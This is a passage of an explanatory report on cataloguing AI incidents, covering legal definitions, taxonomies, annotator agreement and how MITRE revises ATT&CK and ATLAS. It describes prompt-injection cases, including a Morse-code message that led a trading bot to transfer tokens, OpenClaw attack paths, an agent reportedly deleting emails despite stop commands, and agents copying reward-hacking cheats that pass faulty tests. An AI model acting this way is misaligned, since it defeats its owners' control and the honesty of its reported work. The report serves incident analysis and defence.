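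New York's duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its legislature had earlier considered a definition that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. That covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury
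- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Morse code theft falls far short of that threshold. Nearly half of AIID's 148 new entries are scams, false political material and errors in legal and other formal documents, and most of these would also fall outside the Californian and New York rules. But the duty to report deception could reveal events that journalists would never hear about, since the developer's own staff may be the only witnesses.

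The European definition covers more everyday harm. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition excludes near misses, such as a hospital system recommending a fatal dose and a nurse noticing the error in time, even though engineers could learn as much from that case as from a death.

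Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. The argument, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is that harms that look minor in isolation can be severe in total. This would create more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

### One incident under three kinds of taxonomy

Once a case is in a catalogue, someone has to label it. The main taxonomies sort cases by cause, by harm or by what an adversary did.

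Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), what technology it used and why it failed. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", so annotators can suggest a likely cause when a news story gives few technical details. The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository is simpler. It classifies events by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment.

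The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, and harm that has happened from harm that may happen. The AI Incident Database lists four elements that CSET requires: an entity experienced harm, there was a harmful event or issue, an AI system was involved, and the harm is directly linked to that system's behaviour. Some incidents in the database don't meet all four. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven areas of risk, such as discrimination or malicious actors, with 24 subdivisions.

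ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes attacks on AI systems as tactics and techniques. It also gives techniques a maturity level. This is how the Morse code incident might look under each taxonomy:

| Taxonomy | Possible labels for Incident 1556 |
|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: automated trading. Method: a language model. Potential failure: the system treated a coded message as a valid instruction |
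| MIT causal | A human caused it, intentionally, after deployment |
| CSET | Tangible harm that has occurred: the owner of the tokens lost money |
| MIT domain | Malicious actors, or privacy and security |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection |

Some of these choices are debatable. A human sent the message, but an AI system made the transfer, so another annotator might name the AI as the cause. The MIT domain is also uncertain because the event was both a theft and a security failure.

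The labels group the Morse code incident with different cases. Under ATLAS, it belongs with Incident 1497, in which someone reportedly hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. That case involved no transfer of money, as far as its title indicates, but a defender might be able to use related methods to detect both. Under CSET, the Morse code incident belongs with Incident 1505, in which scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to defraud her mother. This grouping would help an insurer or a consumer agency add up losses, but a detector for cloned voices would not stop a Morse code message.

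GMF would be most useful to a developer trying to repair the trading bot. If the attack worked because the bot accepted instructions from any text it could decode, blocking Morse code would leave other encodings available. A better repair might be to require the owner's approval for large transfers. ATLAS can identify the attack without showing which part of the system should have stopped it.

Some incidents have no adversary. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite commands to stop. GMF can describe this as a failure, and CSET can record whether it caused harm, but an adversary taxonomy is of little use here. Huwyler criticises ATLAS for largely leaving out failures of this kind. ATLAS is therefore a poor choice as the only taxonomy for a general catalogue, though not for a security team looking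 for attackers.

Causal labels can show how much of a catalogue concerns misuse, but the share depends on how misuse is defined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* tagged 51% of incidents as intentional in one version of its data. Huwyler classed 61% of the 133 incidents as misuse, but that category includes employees who use AI tools without their employer's approval and may not intend any harm. Because the definitions and the periods covered differ, the two figures don't show that misuse rose from 51% to 61%.

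All 133 incidents fitted the taxonomy's nine categories, which Huwyler presents as evidence that the taxonomy works. This is weak evidence, because broad categories can fit every case. A better test is whether two people working separately put the same cases in the same categories.

### Whether annotators agree

Suppose two people each sort 100 incidents into misuse and failure, and they agree on 80. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each of them calls half the incidents misuse, they would agree on about 50 even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

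kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For a given percentage of agreement, kappa can be much lower when a category is rare. If each person called only 10 of the 100 incidents misuse, chance alone would produce about 82 agreements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of about −0.11. A catalogue that reports only the percentage of agreement can therefore make its labels look much more reliable than they are.

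For categories with a natural order, such as low, medium and high severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. The comparison of OWASP's expert ranking with incident records produced a weighted kappa of only 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the most relevant test of incident labels, which covered only ten AIID incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research labelled the incidents separately. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers used to test eight language models.

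Several models matched or exceeded the two people's agreement on harm severity, but that agreement was low, at 0.31. The two results also aren't quite comparable, because the researchers measured the models against labels that the two people had settled on together. On EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level after the researchers clarified its instructions, but they developed and tested those clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may partly reflect instructions that happen to suit those cases. They plan to keep some incidents aside for future tests.

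Other studies measured agreement on different kinds of label. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identified the work tasks involved in each incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified how people and organisations responded to incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) assigned each fault in services that run AI models to one of four root causes.

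| What annotators labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks, 100 incidents | 0.89 | 0.76 at first, 0.97 after changes to the prompt |
| Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Root causes of service faults, 31 incidents | 0.89 | Not measured |

These results are much better than MIT's, probably because the questions are more concrete. Engineers with a rulebook and only four causes to choose from have less room to disagree than two people judging from news stories how badly someone's rights suffered. The rise from 0.76 to 0.97 has the same weakness as MIT's result, since the researchers tested the revised prompt on the same 100 incidents.

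None of these studies measures agreement on GMF causes or ATLAS techniques, which are among the most useful labels for repairing a system or detecting an attack. Mylius also used spot-checks in 2025 to roughly estimate the tracker's errors on harm severity across a wider set of cases. About 20% of incidents may have had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were further off.

### Several definitions and several taxonomies

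Sidhu and colleagues treat inconsistent definitions as a more serious problem than competing taxonomies. Legal definitions determine what a company must report, so a company operating in California and Europe may have to report an event in one place but not the other. Even dates can be ambiguous. An incident's end date in a European template could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

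Taxonomies address different questions, so they don't need to be reconciled in the same way. AIID hosts several on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, and MIT's low kappa for severity suggests that they do. Sidhu and colleagues think a database can use several taxonomies effectively, and the Morse code incident supports them, because a single label would have to leave out the loss, the technical cause or the method.

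Someone has to label incidents under each extra taxonomy, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies AIID hosts covers the whole database. In 2024, only 214 incidents had CSET labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Finding out which technical causes lead to the largest financial losses would require incidents with both GMF and CSET labels, and there may be too few of these.

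Language models can do this work far more cheaply, and in the MIT tracker they have labelled 1,600 incidents, almost a whole database. They can also apply a new taxonomy to old cases. But the tracker currently makes the model choose one domain for each incident, even when two fit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested that the model could instead score the relevance of each of the seven domains, so that a case like the Morse code theft could count as both a crime and a security failure.

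## How to classify a method that no catalogue records

Most methods that look new are variations on old ones. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives figures for ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods intruders use against computer networks. Between the April and October release notes, the part covering company networks went from 222 to 227 techniques, from 475 to 479 sub-techniques and from 821 to 842 pieces of software. That is a net gain of 21 programs but only nine techniques and sub-techniques, and the number of tactics stayed at 15. An analyst whose case seems to fit nowhere should therefore expect to add it as an example to an existing entry, and should need strong reasons to add anything larger.

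### A procedure for unfamiliar cases

An analyst can work through an unfamiliar case in six steps:

1. Establish the facts. Separate what logs, court documents or researchers show from what a headline alleges, and note what nobody knows yet.
2. Describe the actor's aim, the action, the AI system's role and the harm separately.
3. Search the catalogue for the same behaviour, whatever tool the actor used.
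4. Add the case at the lowest level that captures what is different about it.
5. Record the evidence, the maturity level and the reasons for the choice.
6. Have a second analyst classify the case from the same evidence, without seeing the first answer.

In the Morse code theft, the thief's aim was to get the tokens, and the action was to put an instruction in a form that the bot would decode. The AI system was the target of the trick and also made the transfer. The harm was the loss of the tokens. An analyst who combined all these details might create a category called "Morse code crypto theft", which would probably never contain another case. The theft belongs with the Brazilian court petition if it is classified by its action, and ATLAS also groups the two together.

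Sources can also use different names for the same attacks, so an analyst who searched only by name could enter them twice. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the label CL-CRI-1131 for a set of attacks in 2026 that another company, CloudSEK, calls Operation Escaneo.

The right level depends on what has changed:

| What is different | What to add | Example |
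|---|---|---|
| Only the details, such as the victim or product | A procedure under an existing entry | The same Morse code trick against another trading bot |
| A more specific way of doing a known thing, which needs its own defence | A sub-technique | Encoding an instruction so that a filter for plain text misses it |
| A different way of reaching a known aim | A technique | Poisoning an add-on that an agent's owner will install |
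| The aim itself | A tactic | Turning stolen assets into money, in a catalogue that covers only break-ins |

Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, suggest asking whether people who use the catalogue would describe or defend against the new behaviour differently. If not, the behaviour probably belongs in an existing entry, which may need broader wording.

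The process has been called "as much of an art as it is a science", which is a good reason to have a second analyst. Annotators seem to agree more when the question is concrete, so "Would the listed defence have stopped this?" is probably a better question than "Is this new?" The second analyst should be free to answer that nothing fits. If the two analysts disagree, the catalogue should keep both answers, because a badly worded entry may have caused the disagreement.

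### The four principles of the Fight Fraud Framework

Bergeron and colleagues wrote their test for the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which MITRE published in April 2026. It catalogues methods of online financial fraud, at first those that banks encounter. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds were among the companies that helped to develop it. Four principles govern what goes in and at what level:

- The bank must see the effects of a technique during the incident.
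- The incident must include a cyber-based technique, such as phishing or malware.
- A technique must describe what the fraudster does, rather than a tool or a person.
- If fraudsters do the same thing in several ways, the general action is a technique and the variants are sub-techniques.

The rule about visible effects excludes methods that a bank could never detect, though F3 includes some preparation, such as creating fake documents, presumably because the bank sees the documents later. An AI catalogue would also have to specify who must be able to see the effects. A chatbot's developer may see a request for a scam call script, while the phone company sees the call and the bank sees the payment. A catalogue limited to what one of these firms can see would leave out most of the scam. It could instead record which kind of firm can see each technique.

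F3's cyber rule excludes forged paper cheques cashed at a counter, so if a gang went back to paper, F3 would no longer cover its methods, even if it committed as much fraud as before.

Describing behaviour instead of tools is especially useful for AI misuse. Under this rule, "Used a chatbot" is not a technique because it names only a tool. A fake website is classified under the technique "Create Fake Materials" and the sub-technique "Fake Website", whether a person or a model wrote it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes ATT&CK's approach similarly, stating that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions.

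This reasoning works less well when the AI system is the target. Older categories have no obvious place for attacks that make a model obey instructions hidden in a web page. ATT&CK's October release added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

### When a new tactic is justified

Five of F3's seven tactics come from ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defence evasion and execution. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that MITRE added the other two, positioning and monetization, because fraud depends on moving and extracting value as well as on gaining access.

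Positioning means collecting or changing data, or otherwise preparing for the fraud, after getting in. Monetization means converting assets, often stolen ones, into funds or value that the criminal can use. Suppose a criminal logs in to a customer's bank account with a stolen password, which is initial access. Changing the phone number on file is positioning, because it keeps the bank's warnings from reaching the customer. If the criminal then transfers the balance to another account and buys cryptocurrency with it, the purchase is monetization.

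A bank could act at either of these added stages, for example by delaying large transfers after a change of phone number. But an analyst with only the five older tactics would have no natural place to record either stage. A single unusual case rarely justifies adding a tactic, but a new one is justified when, as here, several techniques share an aim that no existing tactic describes.

Bergeron and colleagues expect tactics to change little, because fraudsters' goals are unlikely to change. They allow new tactics to be added for new goals and for old goals that the catalogue had left out. Monetization, for example, was already an old goal for criminals in 2026, but it had not been needed in a catalogue of break-ins.

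Even useful tactics can overlap. F3's definition of execution includes starting transactions that "convert stolen data to money", which is very close to monetization. Two analysts could reasonably put the transfer in the example under different tactics. F3 allows a technique to appear under several tactics, so analysts don't have to choose, but anyone adding up techniques by tactic will count some of them more than once.

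### Methods seen only in research

F3 draws on methods that fraudsters have used in real incidents. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also includes methods that only researchers have used. To keep the two apart, MITRE added maturity levels in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines them by the evidence for each technique:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
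| Demonstrated | It worked in an exercise with simulated attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident |

Without these labels, a security team might spend its budget defending against an attack seen only in the laboratory, believing that criminals already use it. To avoid this mistake, editors might leave the attack out until it harmed somebody, leaving defenders without a warning. With the labels, editors can include the attack and say how strong the evidence is. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that readers can now filter ATLAS by maturity.

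A maturity level doesn't show how common a technique is. One incident is enough for "realized", so an attack that one criminal tried once can have the same label as an attack that thousands use every day. An attack could also stay at the lower level, "demonstrated", for years while criminals use it, if victims can't tell that it has happened. A catalogue should also give the number of known cases and the date of the latest one.

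### Deriving techniques from the OpenClaw cases

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, the agent that reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails, shows how quickly incidents can be recorded as techniques. MITRE (2026) studied four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and released its findings on 9 February.

In one case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and was able to obtain login details for connected services. In another, researchers put a poisoned add-on in a public registry and exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the add-on look trustworthy. The third case involved a link that could give an attacker control of the user's computer, and the fourth involved a web page with hidden instructions that could give an attacker lasting control of the agent.

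MITRE matched what happened in each case to ATLAS techniques, added techniques where it found gaps, and drew the results as a graph of possible attack paths. Prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were common. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes such techniques as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. But researchers had found or demonstrated all four attacks, so the graph mostly shows what researchers chose to try. A step that many of these attacks share may still be a good place for a defence, but it isn't evidence of what criminals prefer.

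MITRE says it discovered seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw". This label defines the techniques by tool instead of by behaviour, even though other agents also read web pages and store their settings in files. MITRE adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. At least one technique in its table, changing an agent's configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. It would be better to describe the general action in the technique and mention OpenClaw in the procedure, so that the entry stays useful after people stop using OpenClaw.

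The maturity labels could also mislead readers. MITRE marks attacks through third-party add-ons as "realized", although the add-on case in its report was a proof of concept. The label must therefore be based on another attack, which the table doesn't identify. If the catalogue gave each case its own maturity level, readers could see which evidence came from criminals and which from researchers.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

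Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered materials from the breach and found that the intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. In October 2026 MITRE added the breach to ATT&CK as a "campaign", a record of related attacks that MITRE can link to techniques.

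*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the attack on one victim, a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the attack and wrote and ran the tools, while the GPT models analysed the data the intruder had collected.

| Part of the attack | New or known? | How to record it |
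|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network, collecting passwords and moving between systems | Known methods | Procedures under existing techniques |
| Writing and repairing tools within hours | A known action done faster | A procedure, with a note on speed |
| Picking out a gateway to industrial equipment | Looking for valuable systems is known, but here the model recognised the target without being told about such equipment | A procedure, with a note on the model's role |
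| Trying to log in to the gateway | A known method, which failed | A procedure, marked as unsuccessful |

Nothing in Dragos's account requires a new technique. The speed was new, and so was the source of the expertise. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied that expertise. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours. That estimate is expert judgement, since nobody carried out the same attack without AI for comparison. But Dragos did see one program for controlling compromised computers go from basic to professional within two days.

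The harm needs its own field here. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) mentions both that the utility's IT systems were compromised and that the intruder tried to breach its industrial systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. If a catalogue recorded only "attack on a water utility", readers might think the intruder had gained control of the water supply.

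An old method used at a new speed or scale usually belongs in its existing entry, and needs a new one only if the defence has to change. Suppose a launderer who used to split cash between five accounts now uses 5,000. A bank could find the five accounts by looking for repeated deposits into the same account. With 5,000, each account might receive a single ordinary deposit, so the bank would have to look for links between accounts. That change in defence could justify a sub-technique.

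### New combinations of old steps

A catalogue can have an entry for every step of an attack but none for what made the attack dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 of their observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. Yet they argue that ATT&CK has no category for what set the most dangerous actors apart, which was their use of AI agents to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

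Their main example is GTG-1002, a spying operation with likely links to China that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Guru and colleagues gave it their highest risk score, 100, but it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This evidence is partly circular because Anthropic designed the score to include how much the model contributed to the harm, so attackers who relied heavily on AI would tend to score higher whatever else they did.

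Even so, a list of techniques doesn't show who chose the next step. MITRE's entry for the same campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning networks to copying databases. Only one, "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", has AI in its name. Most of the descriptions say that the adversary used Claude Code, but a search by technique wouldn't find other campaigns in which an agent chose the next step.

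Guru and colleagues propose new "cross-cutting categories" for linking steps together. A new tactic would be a poor fit, because tactics describe aims and linking steps is not an aim. A field for the AI system's role would work better, and could show whether the system gave advice, wrote tools, carried out steps or chose them. The catalogue could also record the order of the steps, as crime scripts do for money laundering. It would first list an unusual sequence as a procedure. The sequence should get its own entry if unrelated attackers repeated it and a single defence could interrupt it.

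### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Some new patterns have no outside adversary. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had been accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

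The agents could not have learned to cheat from their teammates in the first round, because the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

Other experiments in the study do support the idea that cheating spreads between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

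This is an AI failure, so an analyst has to adapt the questions about aim and action. The agents' immediate aim was to pass the test, and their action was to exploit a fault in it. Agents both cheated and provided examples for others to copy. If this happened in real work, the harm would be that a company accepted faulty code.

Exploiting a faulty test is a known failure called reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The spread of cheats between agents probably deserves a separate entry because it needs a different defence. Repairing the test stops one way of cheating, but agents could still copy other cheats from the shared record. Vaid found that rejecting a cheat gave little protection, so a company may have to keep cheats out of the record. The entry should also list the misleading sentence in the instructions as a possible cause of the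 first cheats.

Vaid's experiments alone would support the level "feasible". A case at Google DeepMind makes "demonstrated" seem reasonable, because it involved a working group of research agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents working on mathematical proofs found false proofs in a shared library of accepted work. tbreak reports that an exploit helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected in some way, for example by warning others, but they could not stop it.

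Evidence from other incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up unwanted behaviour through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it.

ATLAS's highest level, "realized", requires a threat actor, so it can't apply to any of these cases. A catalogue of failures could instead reserve its highest level for failures in ordinary use, outside tests and experiments.

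### Categories that are too narrow or too broad

Very narrow categories are hard to apply consistently. MITRE's OpenClaw table describes "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", "Drive-by Compromise" and "LLM Prompt Injection" identically, as search results, messages and add-ons injecting instructions that the agent executes. An analyst with a new case of this kind would struggle to choose between them. Each narrow category also contains few cases, so analysts take longer to notice that a method is becoming more common.

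Broad categories, such as APG's fraud heading, hide differences that matter to defenders. A defender with a rule for one kind of fraud could claim to have covered every kind.

Coverage figures depend on where editors draw these lines. Suppose a defender has detection rules for eight of ten techniques, or 80%. Editors then split one of the two uncovered techniques into five. The defender now has rules for eight of 14 techniques, or 57%, although its defences have not changed. If the editors had instead split a covered technique into five, and the existing rule worked for only one of them, coverage would also have fallen to 57%. The lower figure would then be useful, because it would reflect four gaps that the broad category had hidden.

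Editors can merge two categories fairly easily, but to split one they have to reread its old cases. The best compromise is probably to keep the categories fairly broad but record each case in detail. If editors record where the instruction was hidden and how it was encoded in each prompt injection case, they can create sub-techniques later without going back to the original reports.

### Software that flags possible new methods

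Analysts can't carefully compare every new case with every entry in a large catalogue, but software can pick out the cases most likely to need a new category. One approach turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and flags any case whose numbers are too far from those of every existing entry. Another uses a language model to choose a category, with "none of these" as an option.

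Either approach will miss some new methods and flag some old ones. Suppose a catalogue receives 1,000 cases a year, ten of which use a new method, and the software flags 80% of those ten and 5% of the rest. It would flag eight cases that use a new method and about 50 that don't, so its precision would be about 14%. This could still be worthwhile, since analysts would read about 58 cases closely instead of 1,000, but they would miss two cases that use a new method.

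Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases is a poor way to find those two, because a sample of 100 would have about an 80% chance of containing neither. A better test is to remove a known technique from the catalogue, run the software on cases that use that technique, and count how many it flags. Repeating this with many techniques gives an estimate of recall. The estimate may be too high, because the software's developers may have had these techniques in mind when they built it.

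The software can also misclassify a case because of how the report is worded. It may label a familiar trick as new because the setting is unfamiliar, as with a Morse code message to a trading bot, or miss a new method that the report describes in conventional terms. Matching is difficult even when two reports describe the same event, as the OECD monitor's duplicate entries show.

New combinations of known techniques are even harder to detect. Software that checked each of Guru and colleagues' 13,873 observations separately could have found a category for every one and flagged nothing. To detect an agent running a whole attack, the software would have to compare the order of the steps and who chose them, which it can do only if analysts have recorded both.

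## How to revise a catalogue and measure how far behind it is

When a case needs a new entry, editors have to change the catalogue without breaking references in older records. A report from 2024 and companies' detection rules may refer to the same entry by its identifier. Deleting the entry would leave those references pointing to nothing, and giving its identifier to a different method would make them wrong in a way readers may not notice.

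### Seven kinds of change

Most revisions combine a few basic changes. The examples below come from MITRE's ATT&CK, except for the edited entry, which is from ATLAS.

| Change | What editors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Create an entry with a new identifier | "Query Public AI Services", April 2026 |
| Edit | Change the name or wording of an existing entry | "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" |
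| Merge | Combine several entries | "Impair Defenses" and two of its sub-techniques became "Disable or Modify Tools" |
| Split | Divide one entry | "Defense Evasion" became "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" |
| Revoke | Retire an entry and name its replacement | "Default Credentials" now leads to a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials" |
| Deprecate | Retire an entry without a replacement | "Abuse Accessibility Features", for mobile phones |
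| Restore | Bring back a retired entry | "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", October 2026 |

MITRE also defines deletion, which removes an entry from the data altogether. Editors should almost never do this, because someone who finds the old identifier in a report then can't look it up.

MITRE publishes a log of its editors' changes in two versions, one for people to read and one for software. The readable version shows the old and new value of each changed field, including the names of added contributors. Each catalogue entry also has a version number, but readers need the modification date as well, because the number stays the same when editors only correct a typo or a link. For example, MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) was still at version 1.0 after a change in May.

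Anyone who labels a case should record which version of the catalogue they used. "T1562 in ATT&CK version 18" still has a definite meaning, although MITRE has since retired T1562.

### How version 19 replaced "Impair Defenses"

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic covered both intruders who hide, for example by disguising malware as an ordinary file, and intruders who switch off the victim's security software. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), an article from the security software company D3 Security, explains that defenders need to look for more evidence of a hidden intruder but should act immediately when someone disables a defence. Version 19 therefore replaced the old tactic with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Some techniques appear under both because an intruder's intent isn't always clear.

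The technique "Impair Defenses" (T1562) belonged to the old tactic. MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into "Disable or Modify Tools" (T1685) and gave the other sub-techniques new identifiers. According to Positive Technologies, MITRE also published a crosswalk in two machine-readable formats. The crosswalk lists the type of each change, so a company can pick out the entries that need attention. Most technique identifiers stayed the same.

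A program can follow a merge automatically, because T1562 has only one destination, but a split requires judgement. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the software company Elastic, tells users to decide whether each affected rule detects an intruder who is hiding or one who is disabling a defence.

MITRE gave Stealth the identifier of the retired tactic, TA0005, a choice other catalogues should avoid. This keeps old rules working, as D3 Security points out, but they now refer to a narrower set of behaviour. Elastic marks outdated rules with a warning, but users have to find the affected dashboards and reports themselves. These can keep showing plausible figures after their meaning has changed, which is worse than if they stopped working.

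The change also affected links from ATLAS. In July 2026, MITRE (2026) still linked the Defense Evasion tactic in ATLAS to TA0005. In its OpenClaw report, MITRE had used that ATLAS tactic for changes to an agent's configuration that can disable its security features, behaviour that now fits Defense Impairment better than Stealth in ATT&CK. Someone therefore needs to check the links between two catalogues after each release of either one.

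### How new categories break trends

Elastic's software stores a copy of the label with each alert, so changing a rule affects only new alerts. Suppose a company receives 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, of which 60 concern hiding and 40 concern disabled defences. After the change, the monthly count on its TA0005 chart would fall from 100 to 60 even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

Elastic's solution is to chart both new tactics together, which would bring the total back to about 100. The totals might not match exactly, because MITRE moved a few techniques to other tactics and techniques that now belong to both new tactics could count twice.

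A larger reorganisation in 2020 shows how misleading totals can be. According to MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020), the number of techniques for company networks fell from 266 to 156, while MITRE introduced 272 sub-techniques. The total fell by 41% counting only techniques but rose by 61% counting sub-techniques as well, and neither figure measures a change in what attackers could do.

For the same reason, research can be out of date on the day it appears. Guru and colleagues published their study of banned accounts five weeks after version 19 came out, but they had labelled the activity using version 18. They found that 54.9% of the accounts used Impair Defenses. A researcher who repeats the study with version 19 can't get a comparable figure by adding the percentages for the techniques that replaced it, because one account may use several of them. If 40% of accounts used one replacement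 and 30% used another, the combined share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The researcher would need the labels for each account to calculate the exact share.

Keeping the old labels beside the new ones prevents much of this trouble. For a year after a major change, editors could also label new cases under both versions, so that readers can see how the old and new counts relate. A published crosswalk between the old and new labels lets people outside the organisation convert between them too.

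When splitting a category requires judgement, editors can recode a random sample of its old cases. For example, if analysts reread 200 of a catalogue's 2,000 old Defense Evasion cases and find that 130 involve only hiding, the estimate for the whole collection is 65%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The sample should include enough cases from each year to estimate each year separately, because applying one average to every year would hide any change in the mix. A language model could recode all 2,000 cases, and comparing its labels with the analysts' labels for the 200 would show how often it was wrong.

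### Retired entries that return

Retired entries sometimes turn out to be useful again. The mobile technique that MITRE restored in version 20 of ATT&CK had been absent for about four years. It last appeared in version 11, which was replaced in October 2022, according to MITRE's *Version History*. Earlier, version 18 restored "Abuse Accessibility Features", which MITRE had deprecated in version 7, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. That entry was missing for about five years.

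An entry can return because attackers have gone back to a method or because editors have changed their minds about how to classify it. Two restorations are therefore weak evidence about what attackers do. But the persistence of structuring is a reason to expect other old methods to last or return.

Editors should keep a retired entry's description, indicators and detection rules, and record the date of its last known case. They could label a method "dormant" when it has no recent cases but could still work. A defender might switch off a dormant method's rules to avoid false alerts, but wouldn't have to write them again if the method came back.

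### What faster releases cost

If a method becomes known at a random time, the wait for the next release averages half the interval between releases, even if the editors have already finished their work.

| Catalogue | Schedule | Average wait for a release |
|---|---|---|
| APG's regional typology report | Yearly | 6 months |
| ATT&CK | Every April and October since late 2020 | 3 months |
| ATLAS | Monthly since 2026 | About 2 weeks |

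MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. It listed updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, one to seven months apart. Cunningham and Dotter describe the move to monthly releases and new rapid response reports for major events. The OpenClaw investigation appears to have been the first of these reports, and came out six days after the latest case it covered.

Because the OpenClaw report was produced quickly, some of it was unfinished. For three techniques, including a malicious link and an escape from the agent's contained environment, it listed the defence as "Still Under Investigation". A longer review might also have caught the three techniques with identical descriptions. Publishing may still have been right, because people were already using OpenClaw and could act on the rest of the report. Editors can mark unfinished entries as provisional and set a date for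 a second review.

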